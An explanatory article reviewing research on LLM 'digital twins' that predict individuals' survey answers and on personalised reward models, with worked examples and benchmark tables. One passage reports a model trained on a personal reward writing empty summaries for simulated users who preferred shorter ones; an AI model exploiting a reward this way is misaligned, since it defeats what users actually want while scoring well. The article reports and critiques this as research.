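If Carla's interview includes nearly the same question as the test, her twin only has to copy her reply. Peng and colleagues raised this worry about the original version of Park and colleagues' study. For the latest version, the researchers checked for such overlap by comparing all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions, first with GPT-4.1 and then by hand. They dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions, including one about whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up, which was worded almost the same way in the interview. With all 177 questions included, the interview twin's accuracy would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

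The screening removed duplicate questions, but not answers that came up in conversation. Finding Carla's answer in something she said an hour earlier is useful, so there is a case for counting it. But it won't help with topics she never mentioned, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't separate the two cases.

The test material may also overlap with the model's training data. The General Social Survey has run since 1972, and language models have probably seen many of its results. A model could learn the common answers from those results, but not Carla's. The overlap also can't easily explain why the interview twin beats the demographic twin by nine points, since both run on the same model. Overlap is a bigger problem with famous experiments. People often stick with the default option, and the mega-study's twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment on it but not at all in a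 new version. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the published result.

Outsiders can check only part of Park and colleagues' work. Academics can apply for the survey answers and the twins' predictions, but the researchers have not released the interviews, which contain life stories that are hard to anonymise, so nobody else can search the transcripts for leaked answers or try other methods on them. Independent checks would be valuable because three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that. The data from Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study are public.

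### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues grouped the twins' errors into five distortions. Park and colleagues then tested their own twins for the same distortions, using the General Social Survey and the economic games, and got more favourable results on several.

The mega-study's twins had too little individuality. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were 0.175 of the scale away from those of the same model with no personal data, but 0.252 away from the person's. Low variation can be reasonable, because the safest prediction is close to the average when a forecaster knows little about someone. If predictions correlate 0.2 with the answers, the set with the smallest squared error varies only a fifth as much as the answers do. But twins meant to represent a whole population need realistic variety, and a twin that stays near the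 average is of little use for learning about Carla. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues' demographic twins matched the model without personal data 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Twins given interview and survey answers matched that model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

A twin stereotypes when it answers as a typical member of the person's demographic group would. In the mega-study, the full twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic twins (0.132 of the scale away) than to the person's. Some closeness is inevitable, since the full data include the demographics. Park and colleagues' best twins agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction, by 3.6 points. But they still matched people's opinions too closely to their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.38 among these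 twins and 0.26 among the participants. If Carla is a liberal who favours the death penalty, her twin may well predict that she opposes it.

Accuracy also differed between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 points for demographic twins and 2.7 for twins with interview and survey answers, while the participants' own consistency differed by 3.5. The groups that the twins predicted worst were also those whose answers changed most over two weeks, so unequal accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents some groups less well. Moderates were among the worst-predicted groups, which contradicts Peng and colleagues' finding. The different measures may explain this, because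 a closeness score favours people who answer near the middle of the scale, where no prediction can be very far from their answers.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The mega-study's twins trusted other people more than the participants did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. These errors are all in the same direction, so averaging over many twins won't remove them. Park and colleagues found almost no left-right lean in their twins' answers, but their questions hardly cover technology, so they can't rule out a bias towards it.

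Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, while participants often got them wrong. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than another makes people more likely to choose the better one. Instructing a model to be Carla doesn't reliably stop it from using facts she has never heard of. In Park and colleagues' study, richer data reduced many of the other distortions but made no difference on their measure of hyper-rationality in the economic games.

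### Attempts to build better twins

Collecting data about people costs much more than running the twins. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, while an interview twin's 244 answers cost about 72 cents at list prices. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore used existing data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that holds more than 900 answers per person for 2023 alone. They built twins of 500 participants to predict the participants' answers to 183 held-back questions.

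They tested 60 combinations of model, amount of data, prompt format and reasoning. To decide which answers to include first, they ranked the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers spread over the options. A question that everyone answers the same way has an entropy of zero and doesn't help tell people apart. More data always helped, but the three quarters of the questions with the highest entropy gave most of the benefit. Letting the model reason before it answered improved the correlation across people without changing accuracy.

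One model had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, measured by how close its predictions were to people's real answers, and another had the highest correlation, 0.590. That correlation is three times the mega-study's, and both were calculated across people. However, the held-back questions came from the same panel as the data in the prompt, and someone's answers about their job and household may largely determine their answers to other questions on those subjects. The results are good evidence that a twin built from existing records can predict answers on familiar topics, but the study didn't test it on new ones.

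A structured profile condenses a person's raw answers into a description, such as personality scores with percentile ranks. In the mega-study, a profile of about 13,000 characters performed much the same as the full 128,000 characters. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, when they used all the data, a record of the original questions and answers beat a narrative summary for all three of their models. A summary can therefore save money, but there is little sign that it gives the model anything it didn't already get from the full text.

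Park and colleagues also converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning, and trained a conventional classifier on the embeddings. The classifier scored 61.6%, slightly below the 62.1% that the same method achieved with five demographic facts. A twin that read the same transcripts scored 69.4%. Averaging a two-hour conversation into one list of numbers probably loses individual remarks that would help predict the answers to specific questions.

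Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on some participants' interviews, survey answers and replies to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in the study. The same training with only demographics in the prompt reached 62.2%, so most of the success depended on information about the individual. But researchers first have to ask hundreds of people the target questions, whereas an ordinary twin can answer a question that nobody has asked before.

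Probability forecasts test more directly whether a twin's success reflects the individual. Park and colleagues had the twins of 200 participants estimate how likely each answer was, then compared these forecasts with a baseline that used the sample's overall percentages for everyone. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the baseline and 1 means perfect forecasts, demographic twins scored 0.03, interview twins 0.21 and twins with both interview and survey answers 0.28. All three were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% chance turned out right about 70% of the time, but the demographic twins' forecasts contained almost no information about the person.

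The economic games show why such a test is needed. The fine-tuned model with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.24, lower than that of any ordinary twin. It did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. The version with only demographics gave everyone exactly the same answers in all five games, and its error was 0.25.

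## Training a reward model that differs from person to person

A digital twin usually gets its information about a person from text in the prompt. The alternative is to train a personalised reward model on people's choices between responses. The training data need only one addition, an anonymous ID on each preference pair for the person who labelled it.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by André Barreto and colleagues, describes the possible gain as a game. A player picks one of two responses, then meets a randomly drawn user and wins if the user prefers that response. If 51% of users always prefer the first response and 49% the second, the player can't expect to win more than 51% of the time. A player who meets the user before picking can win every time. More generally, let z be the probability that a particular user prefers the first response. The gain from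 knowing the user is

average of max(z, 1 − z), minus max(average z, 1 − average z)

This is never negative, but it is zero when every user leans the same way, however much they differ in how strongly they lean.

To achieve this gain for Carla, a model has to infer what she likes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits each person's labelled pairs into a reference set, which the model uses to infer the person's preferences, and a target set, on which it has to predict their choices. Seen users are people whose labels are in the training data, and everyone else is an unseen user. Some designs work only for seen users, but most of a chatbot's customers have never labelled anything for its developer.

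### A separate model for each person

The most direct design is to train a reward model on Carla's labels alone. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, summed only over her pairs. This prevents Anna's labels from distorting Carla's model, but also from improving it, and a new user's model has no labels to train on. Nobody will label as many responses for their own chatbot as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT.

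*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) keeps one model per person but greatly reduces what each model has to learn. Everyone answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking one of several responses to each. GPT-4o reads all the questions and responses, but not anyone's choices, and proposes features on which the responses differ, such as humour. A small language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The final score is an average weighted by the probability the model gives each score, so a response with a 45% probability of a 3 and a 55% probability of a 4 gets 3.55.

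All that remains to learn from Carla's choices is a weight for each feature, and the main experiments use 20 features. Her score R for a response is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by her weight for that feature, and

P(Carla picks response k) = e^R(k) / (sum of e^R(j) over all the responses j)

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the weights to make Carla's choices as probable as possible. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best. Fitting her weights requires nobody else's labels, so her choices can stay on her own device. The main weakness is that if Carla cares about something that GPT-4o didn't propose as a feature, no set of weights can express it.

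### User identifiers and learned embeddings

A developer can also train one reward model on everybody's pairs, with an identifier such as "user 17" at the top of each prompt. The loss is the usual one, and all users share the same parameters. The model's scores differ between people only because of what it has learned to associate with each identifier. The text "user 17" contains no information about Carla, so it helps only if her pairs were in the training data, and this method therefore can't personalize scores for a new user. Identifiers may also mislead the model, because "user 17" and "user 18" look alike even if the two people have opposite tastes.

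Li and colleagues replace the written identifier with numbers that training can adjust. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. Their method places extra vectors in front of the prompt, ten of them in the Reddit experiment. These vectors are the user's embedding, and for user i it is

e_i = e_0 + o_i

where e_0 is shared by everyone and o_i is that user's own offset. If the user has also supplied a description of themselves, its text goes in as well.

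The method trains the chatbot directly, with no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which derives a score from the language model's own probabilities:

s(y) = β log(π(y | x, u) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. A response gets a high score if training has made it more probable than it was at the start. For each preference pair, the loss is

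−α log sigmoid(s_u(chosen) − s_u(rejected)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(s_0(chosen) − s_0(rejected))

The first term computes the scores with the embedding of the person who labelled the pair. The second replaces that embedding with e_0 for the same pair. The number α sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.5 in the experiments on simulated preferences.

The second term is necessary because a new user starts with e_0 alone, and the first term can't determine e_0. Adding a vector to e_0 and subtracting it from every offset would leave each person's embedding, and therefore the first term, unchanged. The second term trains e_0 to work without an offset, so a new user gets roughly what an ordinary non-personalised model would give them. A description of the new user can improve on that, but their labels can't until somebody trains an offset for them.

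Li and colleagues also tried a version in which each person's embedding is a weighted mixture of K shared ones, so someone with few labels needs only K weights rather than a full embedding. They used K = 10 and K = 100 for PRISM.

### Inferring a person from a few labelled pairs

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder network to infer a hidden variable z from some of a person's labelled pairs. This variable is a short list of numbers that represents whatever makes the person's choices differ from other people's. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), stores nothing about individual users during training.

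Suppose Carla has labelled four pairs. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding. The encoder processes the four pairs, with her labels, and combines them into a probability distribution over z. The reward model then takes a value of z drawn from this distribution, together with a new prompt and response, and returns a score. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

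average of log P(label | pair, z) − KL(q(z | her labelled pairs) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions of Carla's choices. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for Carla, p is a standard distribution, the same for everyone, and KL measures how far apart they are. This penalty discourages the encoder from inferring more about Carla than her labels justify. It also keeps different users' values of z in the same region, so the reward model is likely to work with a new user's z.

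When a new user arrives, the encoder takes their labels as input, and nothing has to be retrained. Poddar and colleagues envisage each user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey set. The encoder has to work with any selection of answers, so for larger datasets they repeated each training pair four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same person's other labels.

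The resulting scores can be on very different scales for different people. If Ben always chooses consistently, a wider gap between his scores always makes his labels a little more probable, so training can keep widening the gap. Suppose three responses score 0, 5 and 10 for Ben and 0, 1 and 2 for Carla. Training a chatbot on both sets of scores would push it far more towards pleasing Ben. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average probability that the person prefers the response to others in the data, which is the Borda count computed for one person instead of a crowd. In this example, the best response's average against the other two is 0.997 for Ben and 0.81 for Carla.

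The same ambiguity arises in *PerSPL* (2026) for a different reason. The method supplements a user's few labels with a shared pool of unlabelled responses, which the reward model labels by predicting the user's judgments. A raw score doesn't show whether the user would approve of a single response, so the method fits a separate mapping from scores to probabilities for each user. It then trains on the real and inferred labels together, and repeats the process. Inferred labels require no extra work from the user, but they can reinforce the model's early mistakes about that user.

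Group preference optimisation (GPO), by Zhao and colleagues, also infers preferences from examples. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) describe it as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts a group's preferences from embeddings of its earlier ones. The input is a set of questions and answers with the group's known preferences, followed by answers the group has yet to judge. All groups share the network, which is trained to give high probability to the preferences it hasn't seen. A new group only has to supply examples. Poddar and colleagues note that GPO predicts preferences among discrete answers to a question, whereas VPL scores long responses. Ryan and colleagues apply GPO to individuals, in effect treating each as a group of one.

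Inferring a person's preferences from examples can go systematically wrong even with unlimited labels. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove this for a simplified single-layer transformer. The model averages the person's labelled pairs into a summary, then converts the summary into a prediction with a fixed linear map learned from other people.

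Suppose responses differ on only one feature, always by exactly 1, and Carla's weight on it is θ. Each choice scores +1 if she picks the response with more of the feature and −1 if she picks the other. Her average score approaches tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.91 for a weight of 3. A linear map that is right for a weight of 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates a weight of 3 as 1.96. It would then predict that Carla picks the response with more of the feature 88% of the time, when the true figure is 95%. Asking her more questions wouldn't help, because this calculation already uses the exact value that her average approaches.

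To remove this bias, Sun and colleagues record how long each choice takes. A quick choice suggests a strong preference, which "A" or "B" alone doesn't show, and they prove that this extra information removes the bias. The paper also claims that adapting to new people from choices alone is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures", but its theorem doesn't establish that. In the example above, a network that could compute the inverse of tanh would recover Carla's weight exactly from her choices. Response times are also noisy, since long answers take longer to read and people get interrupted.

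### Shared features with personal weights

Anna and Carla may give opposite labels because they weigh the same qualities differently. If so, a model can use everyone's labels to help learn what the qualities are, and it needs Carla's own labels only to learn how much each one matters to her. FaST uses this structure with features that GPT-4o proposes, but a reward model can also learn the features from people's choices.

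Suppose response A scores 1 higher than response B on brevity and 2 lower on detail. Suppose also that Carla gives brevity a weight of 2 and detail a weight of 0.5, while Anna gives brevity 0.5 and detail 1.

| Whose weights | Brevity weight | Detail weight | Score of A minus score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 0.5 | 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Anna | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5 | 18% |
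| Average of the two | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.25 | 44% |

The average weights describe neither Carla nor Anna, because they predict a near-even choice on a pair about which both have a fairly clear opinion. A pooled reward model would have the same problem if Carla and Anna labelled this pair many times, because it would predict their combined vote share, which is 46%.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write each person's reward as

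r_i(x, y) = θ_i · ψ(x, y)

where ψ returns the shared features of a response and θ_i holds person i's weights. They fit both at once, by making everyone's labels as probable as possible. Their guarantees assume that the weights of the people in the data are diverse enough to vary in every direction. If nobody in the training data cares about humour, for example, the choices can't reveal a humour feature, and a new user who does care about it has no weight with which to express this.

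Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, arrive at nearly the same design from research on recommendations. Imagine a table with a row for each user, a column for each possible response and a score in each cell. Almost all the cells are empty, but if people differ in only a few ways, every row is a mixture of the same few basic rows, and a small number of comparisons per person can fill in the rest. Language models can produce far too many responses to list, so LoRe replaces the basic rows with B reward functions that can score any response. These can be as simple as B new outputs on an existing reward model whose other layers stay frozen. The loss is

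sum over people i of the average over i's pairs of −log sigmoid(w_i · (R(chosen) − R(rejected)))

where R returns the B scores and w_i holds person i's weights. Averaging within each person first stops someone with 3,000 labels from counting a hundred times as much as someone with 30. To add a new user, LoRe freezes R and fits only the B weights to that person's labels, with the same loss.

LoRe also requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to sum to 1. Carla's weights of 2 and 0.5 would become 0.8 and 0.2, and her chance of preferring A would fall from 73% to 60%. Anna's would become 1/3 and 2/3, and her chance would rise from 18% to 27%. Scaling up the shared scores could restore one of these figures but not both, because Carla's original weights add up to 2.5 and Anna's to 1.5. The rule preserves the ratio between each person's weights but loses how decisive that person is.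 Because weights can't be negative, LoRe can represent a dislike of humour only if one of its B functions already favours seriousness.

Barreto and colleagues call the shared functions reward features. For a new user, they also keep the features fixed and learn only the user's coefficients, which is a simple classification problem. The features are not labelled. Mixing them together and adjusting everyone's coefficients to match leaves every score unchanged, so a single feature is as likely to be a blend of brevity and politeness as brevity alone.

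A weighted sum has another limitation when a feature directly measures brevity. If Carla's weight on that feature is positive, a shorter response always scores higher, down to an empty one. Bose and colleagues describe pluralistic alignment (PAL), a method by Chen and colleagues. One version of PAL avoids this problem by giving each person an ideal point, which is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, and scoring each response by its distance from that point. Carla's ideal response could then be 50 words long, and responses of 5 or 500 words would both score lower.

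When there are too few labels even to fit weights, a method can sort people into clusters. Park, Liu and colleagues analyse a version with one reward model per cluster. This gives each model more data but treats the members as identical, so it is wrong about anyone who differs from the rest of their cluster. *P-GenRM* uses clusters to supplement its inferences about each individual. It computes an embedding of each user's inferred preferences, groups the embeddings around k centres and trains these centres, called prototypes, to predict their members' choices. At test time it works at both the individual and prototype levels, which is meant to help when the model has inferred someone's preferences incorrectly or when a new user has given little feedback.

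The shared part of the model depends on how many people labelled the data, not just on how many labels there are. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new people. With many raters, the limit is roughly proportional to

√(W/(mn) + D/m)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of labels from each, W measures how much the loss varies within one person's labels, and D measures how much the average loss varies between people. More labels per person reduce only the first term. Suppose W and D are equal and a developer can afford 10,000 labels. Asking 1,000 people for 10 labels each, instead of 100 people for 100 each, cuts the limit to about a third.

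This formula implies that one label from each of 10,000 people would be better still. But it only describes how well the training loss predicts the loss on new people. A model can't learn how one person's choices relate to each other from a single choice, and Poddar and colleagues say that their encoder needs several labels from the same annotator. So it makes sense to recruit many people and ask each for more than a few labels, but not thousands.

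### Written profiles inferred from choices

A written profile can serve the same purpose as a list of weights, with the advantage that Carla can read and correct it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build the profile from a questionnaire. Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, infers it from as few as 5 to 15 labelled pairs, in three steps.

First, a language model receives a prompt and two responses, with no information about the user. It predicts which response the user preferred and explains why. The method discards the explanation if the prediction was wrong. It repeats this process ten times on random subsets of the user's pairs, tests each batch of remaining explanations on held-back pairs, and keeps the batch that predicts the user's choices best. Next, the language model turns these explanations into a persona, such as a paragraph on what Carla seems to value. Finally, the method searches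 for the most informative of her past choices to use as examples, again making ten attempts and testing them on the held-back pairs. The persona and the examples go into the prompt of a personal judge or a trained reward model.

The method therefore learns only text for each person. Users share the language model and the instructions for writing a persona, and the researchers optimised those instructions once, on PRISM. The search chooses by accuracy on the held-back pairs instead of minimising a standard loss. For a new user, the whole procedure runs again on that person's labels.

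The difficulty is working out why someone chose a response, which Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. If Carla picks a short, friendly answer, the explanation "she likes a friendly tone" predicts her choice correctly even if she only cared about length. The held-back pairs are meant to catch such mistakes, but few people have enough of them. Suppose Carla has five, and there are ten batches of explanations that contain no information about her. If each batch has a 50% chance of guessing each pair correctly, and all the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one batch gets four or more of the five right is 87%. The real batches overlap, which reduces the risk somewhat, but a persona that passes this test could still be wrong.

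### Choosing which pairs to ask about

The new-user problem is the difficulty of predicting the preferences of someone who has supplied few or no labels. The designs differ widely in how much a new user has to do.

| Design | What represents the person | Labels assumed from a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An embedding | None, so they get the shared one |
| Poddar and colleagues | An inferred variable z | 2 to 8 |
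| Ryan and colleagues | A persona and examples | Often 5 to 15 |
| Thonet and colleagues | A weight for each feature | Fewer than 100 |

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 labelled pairs for each new user in its Reddit experiment. PRISM offers far fewer examples to choose from, since the users it keeps took part in only six dialogues on average.

With so few labels, the choice of pairs matters. A pair that nearly everyone judges alike shows almost nothing about Carla. The pair in the worked example is more useful, but if she picks A, that only suggests that her weight on brevity is more than twice her weight on detail. She could love brevity or be indifferent to detail.

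*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method that chooses each question based on the user's previous answers. It assumes that reward functions for qualities such as helpfulness and humour already exist and that only the user's weights are unknown. AMPLe keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights and asks about the pair of responses for which the predicted answer is closest to 50/50. Either answer then makes about half of the possible weights less likely.

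Suppose Carla's weights on brevity and detail must sum to 1, and at first every split is equally likely. She would pick A in the worked example only if her brevity weight were above 2/3, which has a probability of 1/3. A pair that differs by +1 on brevity and −1 on detail would be a better first question, because the dividing line is then at 1/2. If she picks the briefer response, AMPLe allows for the chance that she made a mistake. It multiplies the probability of weights that agree with her answer by 1 − γ and that of the rest by γ, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With γ = 0.1, the probability that her brevity weight is above 1/2 is now 90%, and the probability that it is above 2/3 is 60%. The worked example is now a good second question. If she picks A, the probability that her brevity weight is above 2/3 rises to 93%.

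This update depends only on which response Carla picks, not on how much the two responses differ. Oh and colleagues chose it because the standard update, which uses the sigmoid, can pull the estimate towards an extreme such as caring only about brevity. But ignoring the size of the difference causes a problem when choosing questions. A pair that differs by +0.01 on brevity and −0.01 on detail has the same dividing line at 1/2, so AMPLe rates it as informative as the first question, even though Carla would hardly notice the difference and her answer would be close to a coin toss.

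Poddar and colleagues choose questions by information gain, which in principle avoids this. Information gain is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if z were known. If half of all users firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other, the answer provides one bit of information about z, the maximum for a two-way question. If every user is undecided, the prediction is still 50/50, but the answer provides no information about z. In simulated control tasks, such as steering an agent through a maze to a user's preferred goal, this method reached the same performance with half as many questions. The users were also simulated, so the tests did not include boredom or changes of mind.

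*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a weighted mix of earlier users. The new user compares a few pairs of screen designs, and their answers determine how much weight each earlier user gets. To predict a new choice, the model finds similar pairs that the earlier users labelled and averages their labels using these weights. For example, if users with 70% of the weight preferred the left-hand screen in a similar pair, that pair counts as 70% for the left. This method doesn't require naming or learning any features, but predictions for someone unlike all the earlier users will still be based on those users' labels.

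### From a personal score to a personal response

A reward model only scores responses, so a chatbot needs some way to produce one that scores well for Carla. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, in which an ordinary language model writes n responses and the personalised reward model picks the one with the highest score. Nobody has to retrain the language model, and one copy can serve everyone. But the reward model can only pick from the responses the language model writes. If Carla would like 10% of those responses, eight samples have a 57% chance of including at least one she would like, and sixteen have an 81% chance. Each answer then takes eight or sixteen times as much computation to generate.

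A second approach is to train the language model to take the user into account. In reinforcement learning, a model that chooses actions or writes responses is called a policy. Poddar and colleagues train a policy that receives z as an extra input. They draw many values of z during training so that the policy learns to serve different kinds of users. To personalise the policy for Carla, they infer her z from her labels and feed it in. They tested this on the control tasks but not on language, where their experiments covered only the reward model. Li and colleagues' method doesn't need this step because it trains the chatbot and the user embeddings together.

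Thonet and colleagues instead fine-tune a separate copy of the language model for each person. The language model writes several responses to each question, the personal reward model ranks them, and the language model trains on the ranking. The cycle then repeats, with the best response so far kept among the candidates. Training uses only the order of the responses, so it doesn't matter that scores have different scales for different people.

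Training on a personal reward can also exaggerate a preference. In Li and colleagues' Reddit experiment, the trained model wrote nothing for the three simulated workers who preferred shorter summaries, although the training data contained no empty ones. The researchers count this as a success, since an empty summary is the best response for someone who always prefers the shorter one, but a real person who picks shorter summaries would presumably still want a summary. Preference pairs show how far a person's preference extends only if some of the options go too far.

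Merging avoids training a model for every person. Personalized Soups, by Jang and colleagues, fine-tunes several copies of a language model, each for one preference, such as concise answers or a friendly tone. It then averages their parameters:

merged parameters = λ_1 × parameters of model 1 + λ_2 × parameters of model 2 + ...

where the λs sum to 1 and reflect how much the user cares about each preference. Six models, one for each end of the P-SOUPS dataset's three dimensions, are enough to cover all eight combinations. The method relies on an approximation, because a network with the average of two models' parameters doesn't in general behave like the average of the two. It also needs to know the λs. Oh and colleagues point out that people struggle to state their priorities as precise numbers, and AMPLe is meant to infer them from comparisons. LoRe's weights could serve the same purpose,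 with one language model for each of its B reward functions.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-judge*, do without training or a reward model altogether. They give the same language model two prompts, each describing a different preference, and let the two versions cooperate on every response. One version, the draft model, proposes the next few tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other, the judge model, decides which of them to keep. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the judge model gives it probability p, the rule is as follows:

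1. If q is no greater than p, keep the token.
2. If q is greater than p, reject the token with probability 1 − p/q.
3. After a rejection, discard the rest of the draft and draw a replacement from the tokens that the judge model rates as more probable than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference.

The two versions then swap roles and continue from there.

Suppose an answer to the necklace question can begin with "Gold", "Silver" or "Either".

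| First word | Draft probability q | Judge probability p | Proposed and kept | Added after a rejection | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Silver | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Either | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The final probabilities are exactly the judge model's, so the draft model's preference has no effect on them. This would hold for any numbers, because the rule comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a smaller one draft for it without changing the output. The paper also proves that the tokens follow the judge model's distribution. If the roles stay fixed, as they do in one tested version, the method should therefore write the same kind of text as a model prompted with the judge's preference alone. Any blend of the two preferences has to come from swapping the roles, so that a few tokens follow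 one preference and the next few follow the other.

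## Testing personalised reward models

Testing a personalised reward model requires comparing it with a pooled model trained on the same labels. If both correctly predict 70% of people's choices, the information about individuals has not improved accuracy.

The test pairs should come from prompts that the model didn't see in training. A PRISM participant who rated four answers to one message supplies six pairs. If two of them are in the training data and show that Carla prefers answer A to B and B to C, a model can infer that she prefers A to C without having learned anything about her taste. Some test users should also be absent from the training data, because a method that works for the people in it may fail for everyone else.

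An average score can hide a model's failure for some people. If a model scores 80% for nine people and 30% for a tenth, the average is 75%, but the model does worse than chance for the tenth person. Training on personal tastes may also damage a reward model's judgment on questions where taste should count for little, such as whether a calculation is right or an answer is dangerous. A good test therefore reports results for each person and also checks the model's general abilities.

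### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran most of these checks in 2025. They compared eight methods, nearly all built on Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a user's choice after training on the most data.

| Method | P-SOUPS (6 simulated users) | Personal-LLM (8 simulated users) | TL;DR (5 real annotators) |
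|---|---|---|---|
| Existing general reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Language model shown three similar past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| User identifier in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate reward model for each person | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
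| Li and colleagues' user embeddings | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The paper's abstract reports that methods can differ by 36% when users strongly disagree. This matches the gap on P-SOUPS between two personalised methods, user embeddings and user identifiers. The pooled model could not do well on P-SOUPS, because none of the simulated users agrees with the majority more than 59% of the time.

User embeddings also beat separate models by 6 points on P-SOUPS and TL;DR, and by 2 on Personal-LLM. Dong and colleagues credit the gains to learning from all the users together. With only 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, however, the separate models did better, scoring 74% to the embeddings' 55%.

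The large gains all came from simulated users, who never contradict themselves. On the real annotators, the best personalised method beat the pooled model by 4 points, and most of the others did no better than the pooled model. Only the user embeddings beat the general reward model, which had no further training on these people's choices. In another experiment, the researchers trained that general reward model further. Separate models then scored 65% against the pooled model's 63%, whereas in the table they score 62% against 64%. Differences this small are hard to interpret, especially without margins of error.

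The TL;DR annotators agreed with the majority on 81–87% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would have beaten every method in the table. Those figures slightly overstate how accurate such a model would be, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, better general judgment would probably have improved the predictions more than personalisation did.

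### The user who disagrees with everyone

One of the simulated users in Personal-LLM usually disagrees with the others. The pooled model predicted this user's choices correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 73–86% for six of the other users and 58% for the seventh. A separate model predicted this user's choices correctly 71% of the time.

User embeddings had the best average accuracy but reached only 57% for the dissenter. Reversing all of the pooled model's predictions would have been more accurate for that user, at 65%. GPO was the most accurate method for the dissenter, at 81%, but scored below 50% for two other users. VPL's results matched the pooled model's to two decimal places for all eight users, so either VPL learned nothing about individuals from these data or the table contains a copying error.

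Dong and colleagues also used Personal-LLM to test new users, with 30, 100 or 300 labelled pairs from each.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, which ignores the new pairs | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model with further training on the new pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

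With 100 pairs, GPO scored 85%, the same as separate models trained on the full dataset. This is the paper's most encouraging result for the new-user problem, but it may not hold for real people, whose labels are less consistent. GPO did worse than the pooled model on TL;DR, even for people in the training data.

### The personalisation tax

The personalisation tax is the loss of safety or general ability caused by fitting a model to an individual's preferences. Dong and colleagues measured it with RewardBench, a set of preference pairs in which one response is better by general standards, for example because its reasoning is correct. They trained the existing general reward model further on each dataset and tested it again. The losses were largest on P-SOUPS.

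| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Separate model for each person | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Pooled model | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| User identifier in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 74% |

The paper attributes losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning to personalisation. In these results, the separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and their only 20-point loss was in chat. The pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning.

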